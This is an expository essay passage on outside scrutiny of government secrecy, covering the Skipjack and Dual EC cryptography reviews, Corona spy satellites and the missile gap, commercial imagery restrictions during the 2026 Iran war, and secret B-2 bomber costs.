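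In 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher who was not on the panel, showed that users could defeat Clipper's key-copy feature. This did not contradict the panel's findings about the cipher, Skipjack. The panel had said it needed to examine the key-copy feature, but postponed that work to its final report because the government was still designing parts of the system. Still, a buyer or police chief who read in July 1993 that experts had found Skipjack strong could easily have thought they had approved Clipper as a whole.

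The government declassified Skipjack in June 1998. Within a day, Biham and Shamir had an attack on a shortened version with 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds. Within months, working with Alex Biryukov, they had one on 31 rounds. For the 31-round attack, they looked for differences that can never occur between two messages at a certain point inside the cipher. Any guess at the key that would produce such a difference must be wrong, so the attacker can discard it.

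Their attack on 31 rounds was only slightly faster than trying every key, and it did not work on the full cipher. A decade later, researchers working in the open still knew of no way to break all 32 rounds faster than trying every key. So as far as outsiders have been able to tell, the panel was right that Skipjack had no known shortcut.

But one round is a thin margin, because attacks on ciphers tend to improve. The panel published nothing about how many rounds an attacker could break, so readers could not tell whether Skipjack was comfortably strong or barely strong enough. The NSA may have known the margin exactly and considered it sufficient. Outsiders could not study the margin themselves until 1998, when Clipper hardly mattered anymore.

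Companies and some members of Congress had strongly opposed key escrow, and Lipner writes that it had ended by the early 2000s. The panel's work could not have prevented this, because many opponents objected to the government holding keys at all, however good the cipher was.

### Could the public debate cryptography without the secrets?

In November 1993 Congress ordered a broader study, to be carried out with the NSA's full cooperation. The National Research Council published it as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Of the committee's sixteen members, thirteen had security clearances. The members included Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Hellman, who had fought the agency over DES.

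Officials defending secret policies often told critics, "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us." In 1982, after leaving the NSA for the CIA, Inman had made a more careful version of this argument. He wrote that the reasons for protecting information were often more sensitive than the information itself, so the public could not review them.

The cleared members, who received the classified briefings, concluded that the country could hold the debate over cryptography reasonably well without classified information. They explained that the secrets mattered for particular operations but not for the main policy choices. For example, an official handling a particular operation needs to know which foreign government is doing what, but to set general policy it is enough to know that some governments are friendly and others are not. The committee published its report without a classified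 annex.

The National Research Council committee admitted that it could not tell whether an agency had withheld something. It thought none had, mainly because members with long experience of the agencies heard nothing that conflicted with what they knew, and because the agencies had every incentive to make their best case.

The second reason is good but limited. An agency with a strong secret argument for controlling cryptography would have wanted the committee to hear it, but would have had much less incentive to disclose something embarrassing, such as its attempt to shorten the DES key to 48 bits. The study is therefore better evidence about the case for secrecy than about what the NSA was doing in secret.

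A National Research Council committee recommended that no law ban any form of encryption within the United States and that export controls be loosened but not eliminated. It said the government should try key escrow for its own communications before promoting it aggressively to everyone else. It also urged support for ciphers and products open to public scrutiny. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* quotes the committee's view that public consensus and government secrecy about private-sector security are "largely incompatible".

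Export controls on commercial encryption had lost most of their force by the early 2000s, but the study was probably not the main cause. Software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, and their foreign competitors could already do so.

### Dual EC and its two constants

Ten years after the committee's report, NIST adopted a standard that included an algorithm whose steps were all public, but nobody outside the NSA knew how the agency had chosen two of the algorithm's constants.

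Computers need random numbers to make secret keys. They usually collect a little true randomness and stretch it with a pseudorandom number generator, which uses a secret number to produce a stream of numbers that look random. Some of these numbers become keys, and others travel over the internet unencrypted. An eavesdropper who can work out the generator's secret number from the unencrypted ones can calculate the keys too.

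Dual EC is a generator of this kind. It uses an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. The standard fixes two points on the curve, P and Q. The generator multiplies Q by a secret number s and outputs most of the first coordinate of the resulting point. It then multiplies P by s and uses the first coordinate of that point as the next secret. Computing s from sQ would take far too long, so the output appears to reveal nothing about s.

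There is always some number d for which P = dQ. Someone who knows d can take an output, reconstruct the point sQ and multiply it by d. Since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, the result is the point that supplies the next secret, which lets them predict every later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, so reconstructing sQ takes at most 65,536 guesses.

Williamson's remainder arithmetic gives a small example, with powers in place of multiplication. Suppose the generator keeps remainders after division by 23, Q is 5, and P is 10, the remainder of 5^3, so the hidden relation is 3. If the secret is 7, the generator outputs the remainder of 5^7, which is 17, and its next secret is the remainder of 10^7, which is 14. An eavesdropper who sees 17 and knows the relation can compute the remainder of 17^3, which is also 14. The eavesdropper can then predict the next output, the remainder of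 5^14, which is 13.

Anyone could find the relation by trial with numbers this small, but nobody can feasibly calculate it for the real constants. Whoever chose those constants could still know it, because they could have picked Q and d first and then computed P, or done something equivalent.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007. *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, the slides for their talk, describes an experiment. The two researchers did not know the relation between the official constants, so they replaced Q with a point of their own for which they did know it. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's secret. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a trapdoor and did not know whether the designer knew the relation. They proposed discarding many more bits of each output,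 or generating a new random Q for each use.

A later team tested the attack on working software, again with substituted constants. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, who took part in the work, report in *Dual EC* (2015) that a cluster of 16 processors broke a secure web connection in under three seconds when the server used one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library. Attacks on other libraries took about one to three hours.

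### Why it stayed in the standard

In October 2004, before NIST adopted the standard, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on it, emailed Don Johnson of the security company Entrust to ask where the constant Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He wrote that the designers could have generated Q openly instead, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

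By January 2005 two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom had also found the possible trapdoor, and Ferguson reported it that year to the industry committee drafting a parallel standard. The NSA answered that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices using them to qualify for government certification.

NIST's compromise changed very little. It added instructions for generating other constants but advised against using them, and it certified only products that used the NSA's constants. Companies that wanted to sell software to the government therefore had a strong reason to keep the suspect constants.

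NIST got another chance to fix Dual EC in March 2006, when the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that its outputs were measurably biased, a separate flaw that should disqualify any generator. Discarding more bits would have fixed the bias and also made the trapdoor impractical. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary. NIST accepted this and published the standard in June 2006 with the bias intact.

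In the 2006 version of Dual EC, software could mix extra data into the generator's secret, which often blocked the attack. NIST's March 2007 revision added a step that made the attack work again. The official purpose was to protect earlier random numbers if someone stole the current secret. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have protected those numbers without restoring the attack. That is suspicious, but it does not prove what the people who proposed the change intended.

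Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the possible backdoor in Dual EC to a wider audience in November 2007. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret relation and would not withdraw the algorithm. Most cryptographers assumed nobody would use it, since it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, describing an NSA program to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Outsiders then checked NIST's list of certified products and found Dual EC in dozens of them. RSA's BSAFE library used it by default, and in December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default.

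Outside researchers had found the fault in Dual EC by 2005, before NIST published the standard, and they explained it correctly in public in 2007. NIST acted only after a leak in 2013, advising against using Dual EC within days of the first newspaper reports and removing it from the standard in 2014.

The NSA has not shown how it chose the constants, and no outsider has the number that would prove that a trapdoor exists. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. His account is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA. Edward Felten of Princeton University, another of NIST's reviewers, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and Rivest thought it almost certain.

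The NSA helped choose the tables in DES and the constants in Dual EC, and in both cases officials declined to explain how. Outsiders suspected a backdoor in each. They were wrong about DES and probably right about Dual EC, but for years nobody without inside access could have been sure which suspicion was correct.

### What the reviewers said about NIST and the NSA

In 2014 NIST asked seven outside experts to examine how it made cryptographic standards, and each wrote a separate report. Felten, one of the seven, concluded that "NIST failed to exercise independent judgment but instead deferred extensively to NSA". When NIST was drafting the standard that included Dual EC, nobody on its staff was an expert in elliptic curves, and its few cryptographers spent their time on the parts they understood better. NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they believed there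 was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardize an algorithm that could contain one.

The dependence was partly a matter of law. NIST notes that a 2002 statute directs it to consult agencies such as the NSA. Under a 1989 agreement, either agency could also refer a disagreement over a security technique to cabinet secretaries and ultimately the president, and NIST could not act until it was resolved. That agreement still applied while NIST was drafting the Dual EC standard. Felten thought it would have been inappropriate if anyone read it as giving the NSA a veto. In 2010, the two agencies replaced the agreement with a version that dropped the dispute procedure.

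The reviewers wanted NIST to be able to judge and reject the NSA's advice while still consulting the agency, whose advice had strengthened the DES tables. Rivest suggested that NIST have about 40 cryptographers on staff instead of the handful it had then, and proposed asking the NSA to disclose any weakness it knew of in existing standards. Lipner recommended that NIST allow no unexplained constants or secret components, a rule that would have excluded both Dual EC and Clipper's cipher.

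Several reviewers praised the open international competition NIST had already used to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, the successor to DES, as a better model. Cryptographers could study every design, and users still trust the standard.

The reviewers still could not find out everything that had happened. NIST was willing to show them its correspondence with the NSA, but the NSA had to clear it first, and NIST could only ask it to hurry. Nobody from the NSA attended the reviewers' full-day meeting. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but he did not have enough information to say whether it had been complicit.

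## Spy satellites: how civilians got pictures of their own

Cryptographers outside government could catch up with the NSA using only journals and computers, but counting another country's missiles required photographs of its territory. By the end of the summer of 1960, the US government had used both spy planes and a satellite to take such photographs, and no American civilian had either. The government kept the satellite pictures secret for 35 years, so the public had to argue about Soviet weapons without them.

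### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs much faster than the United States, a supposed difference known as the "missile gap". *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, attributes the belief to Soviet secrecy and boasting, thin intelligence and biased analysis. The CIA released the study with the original documents in 2011.

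In November 1957 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, writes that no hard evidence supported the Soviet figure.

The agencies had recently made a similar mistake about bombers. In July 1955 American attachés in Moscow counted 28 Bison bombers at an air display, and Air Force analysts assumed about twice as many existed. The next year's official estimate was that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. The agencies later agreed there had never been a bomber gap.

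The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error about missiles. In February 1959 he claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and in June the CIA accepted the claim as fact in a paper. By August 1960 the agencies disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963. Air Force intelligence expected 700, the director of the CIA thought 400 was closest, and the Army and Navy expected 200. The Air Force, whose forecast was the highest, also stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. Yet most of the agencies thought the Soviet Union had only about ten ICBMs in place at the time.

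The public heard parts of this. Officials leaked estimates selectively, including to politicians who wanted to discredit President Eisenhower, and the press exaggerated Soviet claims. Failed American launches made news, which hid how well several American missiles were doing.

Secret pictures could not have settled the argument before mid-1960, because the CIA's U-2 spy planes had photographed the main Soviet missile test centers but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might deploy missiles. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet complaints. He ended them after Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 on May 1, 1960.

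### What Corona showed

Eisenhower had approved a satellite program, code-named Corona, in February 1958. According to the CIA, the public knew it as Discoverer, an Air Force program. Each satellite photographed the ground and sent the film back to Earth in a capsule, which an aircraft could catch in mid-air.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) runs US spy satellites. Its *Corona Facts* dates the first Corona launch attempt to February 1959. The thirteenth attempt returned the first capsule on August 12, 1960. A week later, the next satellite carried a camera and 20 pounds of film. It photographed more than 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, about a fifth of the country, and returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

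Analysts can prove that a missile base exists with one good photograph, but to prove that the Soviet Union had no large missile force, they needed photographs of everywhere it might be. A Corona image covered a strip of about 10 by 120 miles, so photographing the whole Soviet Union once would have taken roughly 7,000 images, even without clouds or overlap. For about a year, agencies that believed in a large force could reply that the satellites had not yet photographed the right place.

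Besides the photographs, there was new evidence from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British. In the spring of 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM program was practically nonexistent. His word alone was not enough to change the official figures, but it fitted what the satellites were finding. In June 1961 the main official estimate was still that the Soviets would have 50 to 100 ICBMs by the middle of that year. The Air Force said at least 120, while the Army and Navy said "a few".

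In early September 1961 the government showed the evidence to a panel that included several outsiders with clearances, among them a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories and the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser. New photographs from June and July had identified two ICBM complexes. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 working launch pads and that the government should materially lower its estimate of the threat. On September 21 the agencies put the number at 10 to 25 launchers and expected little growth in the following months. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

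The panel had more evidence than the one that reviewed Skipjack, since it could compare the photographs with Penkovsky's reports and with evidence from Soviet missile tests. But it reported in secret, and the public learned the new figure from a leak. Four days after the estimate, Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had done much to promote the missile gap, wrote in *The Washington Post* that the maximum had fallen from about 200 missiles to well under 50. Readers could not check the new number any better than they could the old one.

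Outsiders who believed in the missile gap were wrong, but so were most officials with access to the secret evidence. The officials learned of their mistake from Corona satellite photographs within about thirteen months. The public could not have learned of it in the same way unless the government published the photographs, which would have shown Soviet planners how much it could see.

### How small an object a satellite can show

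Ground resolution describes how much detail a satellite picture shows. Corona's was about 8 meters at first and later about 2 meters, according to the National Reconnaissance Office. Film has no pixels, so these figures describe roughly the smallest object that an analyst could make out. For a modern digital camera, the usual measure is the width of ground that one pixel covers:

ground resolution = altitude × pixel size ÷ focal length

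The focal length is the distance from the lens or mirror to the point where it focuses light from far away. Light from a patch of ground passes through the lens and lands on one pixel. The patch and the lens form a long, thin triangle, and the lens and the pixel form a small triangle with the same angles. So the patch's width divided by the altitude equals the pixel's width divided by the focal length, which gives the formula.

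For a satellite 681 km up, with pixels 12 micrometers wide and a focal length of 10 meters, each pixel covers a patch of ground about 0.8 meters wide (681,000 × 0.000012 / 10).

At that resolution a car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide covers about six pixels by two. An analyst can count cars in a parking lot but cannot read a license plate. If each pixel covered 10 meters, the car and the road around it would share a single pixel, though a runway or a large building would still be visible. The formula gives the best case, with the camera pointing straight down. Haze, vibration and a slanted view make the picture worse.

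A sharper picture usually covers less ground. A camera with a sensor 10,000 pixels wide photographs a strip about 8 km wide at 0.8 meters per pixel, or 100 km wide at 10 meters per pixel. A company that wants to photograph the whole world every day therefore needs many satellites or must accept less detail.

### The release of the old pictures

Corona took its last images in May 1972. President Clinton ordered the release of the program's images in *Executive Order 12951* (1995), which also covered two related programs, Argon and Lanyard. The order gave officials 18 months to send the images to the National Archives, with a copy for the US Geological Survey. The National Reconnaissance Office's *President Orders Declassification of Historic Satellite Imagery* (1995) says there were more than 800,000 images and that they were released for their value to environmental science.

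The release needed the backing of Vice President Al Gore, who pushed through a separate order for the Corona images, according to *Declassification's Great Leap Forward* (Ruffner, 1996), a CIA historian's account. In May 1995 the CIA also published a 362-page collection of Corona documents at a conference in Washington.

These images let scientists compare a forest or coastline with its state in the 1960s and historians examine the evidence on Soviet missiles. They came too late for use in the argument over the missile gap, and they revealed little about what the newest satellites could do.

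*Executive Order 12951* kept every other spy-satellite image secret until the director of the CIA decided otherwise. It required a review, within five years, of pictures from other obsolete film systems that had photographed large areas. By its own terms, it is also the only executive order that governs the secrecy of these images under the first exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. Someone who requests a later picture therefore cannot rely on the general classification order, which bans using secrecy to hide error or lawbreaking.

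### Companies with cameras in orbit

Civilians got current pictures mainly by buying them. US companies began selling satellite images in the 1990s, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Since 1992, every US operator has needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

Two American companies matter most to journalists today. Planet Labs has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land daily. Vantor, formerly Maxar, sells detailed images, has contracts with fewer news organizations and works closely with the US government. The European Union's civil program, Copernicus, also supplies images, though in less detail.

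Daily coverage lets investigators check past images of a place that nobody thought important at the time. Emily Tripp, who directs the London group Airwars, told CJR that Planet's pictures had helped the group document harm from US actions in Yemen in 2025. The pictures also helped Airwars identify the Israeli vehicles that probably fired on journalists in southern Lebanon in 2023, killing Issam Abdallah of Reuters.

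The US government can limit what these companies sell in several ways. Each license gives it a power called "shutter control", which lets it order the company to withhold images for national security. Because such an order goes to a satellite operator rather than a newspaper, it largely escapes the constitutional ban on prior restraint. The government has never formally used the power.

In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could take high-resolution pictures of the country. KeepTrack (2026) identifies the satellite as Ikonos. Because the purchase was an ordinary contract, a newspaper that wanted the pictures had no government order to challenge in court.

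A third method is to limit the detail in images. KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website and a weak source, reports that US companies could sell images of Israel only at a resolution of 2 meters or coarser, and that the government later relaxed the limit to 0.4 meters. A car covers about two pixels by one at 2 meters per pixel, and about eleven by four or five at 0.4 meters.

In 2020 the government narrowed its powers over licensed companies. It acknowledged that foreign satellites could produce much of the same data, and gave assurances that any restriction would cover the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The 2026 war with Iran showed that those assurances covered little.

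### Outside checks in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 2 CNN published a picture of a smoking operations center at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack. The next day *The New York Times* published a preliminary account of damage to US bases across the Gulf.

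Satellite pictures were also central to the investigation of a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed 175 people, according to CJR. Reporters could not reach the site, but the images showed the damage to the building and the disturbed ground around it. In early March, several news organizations concluded that the United States had probably carried out the strike, apparently by mistake. The Pentagon at first disputed this. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) notes later reports that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible. But in May, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Congress that the military was still investigating.

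Planet began restricting its pictures while these stories were still in the news. On March 6 it announced a four-day delay for new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Within a week it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. The company said it had consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson told The Spokesman-Review that no government had required the change (*Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*).

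On April 4 the delay became indefinite. Planet was now complying with a US government request, according to the Reuters report *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026). The company applied the restriction to images going back to about March 9, but promised to release some case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Planet told its customers that the government had asked every satellite image provider to restrict images voluntarily. Vantor, which had also restricted its images, said it had received no explicit request. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026), an AFP report, quotes Vantor as saying it "independently determines" its own controls. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements how much of the restriction was government policy and how much was commercial caution.

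The 2020 assurances cover only restrictions that the government imposes. When a company agrees to a request, it has no order to contest, and nobody has to show that the restricted area is as small as possible or the period as short as possible. Planet also had a business reason to agree, because defense and intelligence work was its fastest-growing business and had expanded by more than 50 percent in the previous year.

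### Was the restriction justified?

The military reason for a delay is sound, because fresh pictures of a base can show an enemy where to aim and whether the last attack worked. Several news organizations reported that Iran was getting images from China and targeting data from Russia, and in May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images.

According to CJR, however, there is no evidence that Iran used pictures from any American company. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told the magazine that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and that he was not sure an indefinite delay added anything. He guessed that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment, and Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager, suspected the same. Neither had inside knowledge of the decision, and the agencies the magazine contacted declined to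 comment or did not respond.

Lair's argument seems right to the extent that the aim was to protect moving targets, such as ships and aircraft, which will have moved two weeks later. It is weaker for a damaged radar or a repaired runway, because an old picture of either can still help an enemy choose its next target. Even so, a military reason that applies to a few bases does not obviously justify withholding pictures of all of Iran.

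A two-week delay also hinders investigators. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told the magazine that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, because governments are still disputing what happened. The early pictures of the school in Minab came from that period.

### Checking American bases with Iranian pictures

The restrictions made outside checking harder but did not stop it. In May, *The Washington Post* used pictures published by Iran to count damage at US military sites. Kelevitch (2026) explains in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the reporters worked out the locations of 128 Iranian images and checked 109 of them against pictures from Copernicus. They also laid the Iranian images over the last detailed pictures available from Planet.

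The reporters found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, including radars that help warn of attacks. Iran had struck scores more targets than anyone had publicly acknowledged. They also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that did not appear in the Iranian pictures.

Iran had reason to exaggerate and could have altered the images. The European pictures made alteration unlikely for large structures but were too coarse to confirm every detail. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that recent Planet images would have let them be more precise and fully confident that the Iranian pictures were genuine. The total may be too low, because Iran chose which images to release.

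Others used radar satellites, which work at night and through clouds. The research group Bellingcat mapped damage in Iran and the Gulf with radar data from Copernicus. *The New York Times* used Copernicus to show how widely Israel had destroyed towns in southern Lebanon, and Reuters used it to identify a suspected oil spill off Iran's Kharg Island. Some journalists bought sharper pictures from the French company Airbus, usually for a few hundred dollars each.

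The United States had already asked the EU, on May 26, to delay the release of Copernicus images of the Gulf. The EU Council agreed on July 13, six days after American attacks on Iran resumed, and set the delay at 24 hours, as Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reports. This restriction was much milder than Planet's and, unlike Planet's, was a formal decision published in the EU's official journal, where anyone could read the reasons and the area affected.

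### Where control stood in late 2026

Planet had begun to reopen its archive by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But on November 30, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet was limiting images of the Middle East at the US government's request. The limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where the pictures help investigators assess harm to civilians.

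In 2026 the House Intelligence Committee passed a bill to stop satellite companies from sharing "sensitive imagery that could harm national security" with the public. Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* quotes that phrase from the committee's summary. The committee also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), a Russian-language Israeli report on a *New York Times* story.

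Unlike a voluntary request, a law would give outsiders a rule to read and challenge. But a broad definition of sensitive imagery could cover the pictures that showed the damage in Minab and on American bases. The bill would also have limited effect on Iran. NEWSru.co.il quotes Kevin O'Connell, whom it describes as head of the US Office of Space Commerce, as saying that China can easily supply pictures of the same places.

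Foreign satellites give outsiders other sources of images, but a journalist who switches from an American supplier to a foreign one may face another government's restrictions instead. Kelevitch describes five radar satellites operated by Space42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, with a resolution of 25 centimeters. Washington cannot switch them off, but Space42 built them with the Finnish firm Iceye, and Finland follows EU export rules. China launched all of Pakistan's recent imaging satellites.

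Publicly funded civil satellites are also vulnerable. The Trump administration has cut funding for the next satellite in NASA's Landsat program, which photographs the Earth for civilian use, and has asked the agency to study handing the work to private companies. Researchers warned that this could expose Landsat to the same pressure as Planet. Greer's nonprofit, Common Space, wants to launch a satellite, without government funding, for journalists and aid organizations. As of May 2026, it still had to raise the money and find a country outside American control to license the satellite.

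## Stealth aircraft: Congress and auditors against a secret budget

Civilians eventually got their own satellite cameras, but no company could sell them a stealth aircraft. People outside the Pentagon had to judge one from published physics, the cost information the government released and, later, reports by auditors with security clearances. They could work out a lot from the physics, but not what the aircraft cost or how often it would be fit to fly.

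### Why a small echo matters

A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. The strength of an echo depends on the target's radar cross-section, the area that would produce the same echo if it intercepted the radar's energy and scattered it evenly in all directions. Shape and materials affect the cross-section as much as size does, so a large aircraft can have a tiny one.

The energy reaching each square meter of the target falls with the square of the distance, because the waves spread out as they travel. The echo spreads out in the same way on its way back. The strength of the returning signal is therefore proportional to the cross-section divided by the fourth power of the distance. Since a radar needs some minimum signal to notice anything:

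maximum detection range ∝ (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, so halving the cross-section shortens the range by only 16 percent, and cutting it 10,000-fold shortens the range tenfold. If a radar can detect an ordinary bomber 400 km away, it would detect a bomber with one 10,000th of the cross-section at 40 km. If the bomber flies at 900 km per hour, the defenders would have less than 3 minutes of warning instead of nearly 27. They would need about ten times as many radars to watch a border, or a hundred times as many to cover a whole region.

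The formula was in textbooks, and some of the more specialized theory was public too. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how radio waves scatter from an object's edges. An aircraft made of tilted flat panels reflects most of the energy away from the radar, and much of the remaining echo comes from the edges. The US Air Force translated the work, and Lockheed's engineers used it in the 1970s to predict the radar cross-sections of possible designs.

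An outsider with the formula could therefore tell that very short detection ranges were possible and that "invisible" was an exaggeration. The actual cross-sections stayed secret, and because they vary with the radar's wavelength and the angle of view, an outsider could not have learned much from one leaked number.

### The F-117 in secret

The F-117, Lockheed's stealth attack aircraft, first flew in 1981. Its pilots trained at night from a remote base in Nevada, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge the aircraft until November 1988. Journalists had known for years that such an aircraft existed, but not what it looked like. In 1986 a toy company sold a model of the "F-19 stealth fighter" that had the wrong number and smooth curves instead of the real aircraft's flat panels.

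The F-117 also had problems that outsiders could not see. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in its December 1991 review *B-2 Logistics* that the F-117 had been unreliable in its first three years of operation and had needed a lot of maintenance, especially on its stealth features.

Extra secrecy did not always make documents more secure, either. GAO's *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation* (1986) compared Lockheed's handling of documents from a special access program, which may or may not have been the F-117, with its handling of ordinary classified documents. Lockheed managed the ordinary documents well, and government inspectors checked them twice a year, but it managed the special access documents badly and could not account for some of them.

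### Who knew what the B-2 would cost

Northrop began developing the B-2 bomber in 1981. The Air Force planned to buy 133, including one that would remain a test aircraft. For five years the public had no official figure for the cost.

Verne Orr, the secretary of the Air Force, recommended releasing the budget in 1984, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger blocked him then and again in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Led to Sticker Shock*. Orr thought the Soviet Union would learn little from the figure and the Air Force was not being fair to Congress. Weinberger said he was trying to frustrate "the Soviets' desire to know".

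In early 1986 the Pentagon gave congressional leaders an estimate of the B-2's cost, but it was classified, so they could not use it in public debate. Congress was about to choose between the B-2 and more of the existing B-1 bombers. Plenty of information about the B-1 was public. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, complained that secrecy was preventing an informed debate. Congress directed the Pentagon to release the estimate, and on June 3 Weinberger did so in a one-page fact sheet, as the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Bomber Costs Revealed* reported. The sheet listed a total of $36.6 billion for 132 aircraft, or $277 million each, only $12 million more than a B-1.

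This was the first time the public and most of Congress had seen a total, but it was in 1981 dollars, which left out inflation. With inflation, the same plan would cost the government $58.2 billion, or about $438 million per aircraft, according to GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1990). The table gives later estimates, also with inflation included.

| Date of estimate | Aircraft | Total | Per aircraft | Who learned of it |
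|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1986 | 133 | $58.2 billion | $438 million | Congressional leaders early in 1986; the public in June, in 1981 dollars |
| January 1988 | 133 | $67.8 billion | $510 million | A few members of Congress heard in spring 1988 of a rise of at least 20 percent |
| June 1989 | 133 | $70.2 billion | $528 million | The public, that summer |
| April 1990 | 76 | $61.1 billion | $804 million | The public |
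| 1998 | 21 | $44.3 billion | $2.11 billion | The public |

The Pentagon presented its case for the B-2 in public for the first time in July 1989, within days of the aircraft's first flight. It had already invested $23 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Has ‘Sticker Shock’ Over B-2*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-2 Is Still Flying* called that summer's arguments the first public debates about the bomber since the program began in 1981.

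A Northrop spokesman called the shock over the price "a little bit of a phony deal", and he was partly right. Most of the apparent doubling, from $36.6 billion to $70.2 billion, came from adding inflation. In constant 1981 dollars, the estimate had risen about 20 percent, to $43.8 billion. But the Pentagon had chosen to publish the 1981 figure without inflation, and the new total assumed $6.2 billion in savings that GAO considered uncertain.

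Officials and critics disagreed about how much Congress had known. General Larry Welch, the Air Force chief of staff, said that "dozens and dozens" of people in Congress had known all the details. Representative Mike Synar, who attended classified briefings by the Air Force and Northrop, called the briefings confusing and not candid. Both accounts could be true, because members can receive every official figure and still have no way to check it.

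GAO could audit the B-2 program, and it had sent Congress five classified reports on the bomber since 1986. In August 1988 it reported that the contractors had started building before the design was complete, which had led to many defects and left unfinished work for the final assembly plant. Members of Congress who read this could not use it in public. In February 1990, in its first unclassified report on the bomber, GAO warned that under the plans at the time the government would provide more than $48 billion and order 31 aircraft before tests of the critical requirements were complete.

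The Pentagon cut the planned production run that April, and Congress later limited the fleet to 20. In 1996 President Clinton had the last test aircraft upgraded for service, bringing the fleet to 21. Open debate probably contributed to the cuts, but the Soviet threat the bomber was meant to counter was also disappearing.

The smaller fleet also explains much of the final price of $2.11 billion per aircraft. Development cost $24.7 billion, or about $1.2 billion for each of 21 aircraft. Spread over 133 aircraft, it would have been about $190 million each. Secrecy added less. Robert Costello, a former Pentagon undersecretary, estimated that it raised the program's cost by 5 percent, or more than $1 billion by 1989. One former Northrop supervisor said he was not allowed to know what some of his own employees were working on.

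### The 1987 reporting law in practice

Congress passed section 119, the law requiring yearly reports on special access programs, in December 1987, between the two disclosures of the B-2's cost. The same act required separate cost reports on the B-2, the Advanced Cruise Missile and the Navy's Advanced Tactical Aircraft, which became the A-12 (Maroni, *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*, 1989).

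The Pentagon was poorly prepared to report on its secret programs. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1988) found that the Pentagon had no clear definition of a special access program, could not say how many it had, and kept no complete list, citing security. Officials had also justified the extra secrecy by calling a program sensitive, without showing that ordinary classification would not protect it.

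GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) reported that more organizations were reviewing the programs, but that some had trouble getting access in time and that the Air Force and Navy were not fully following the Pentagon's own reporting rules. By December 1992, GAO was reporting that oversight had increased.

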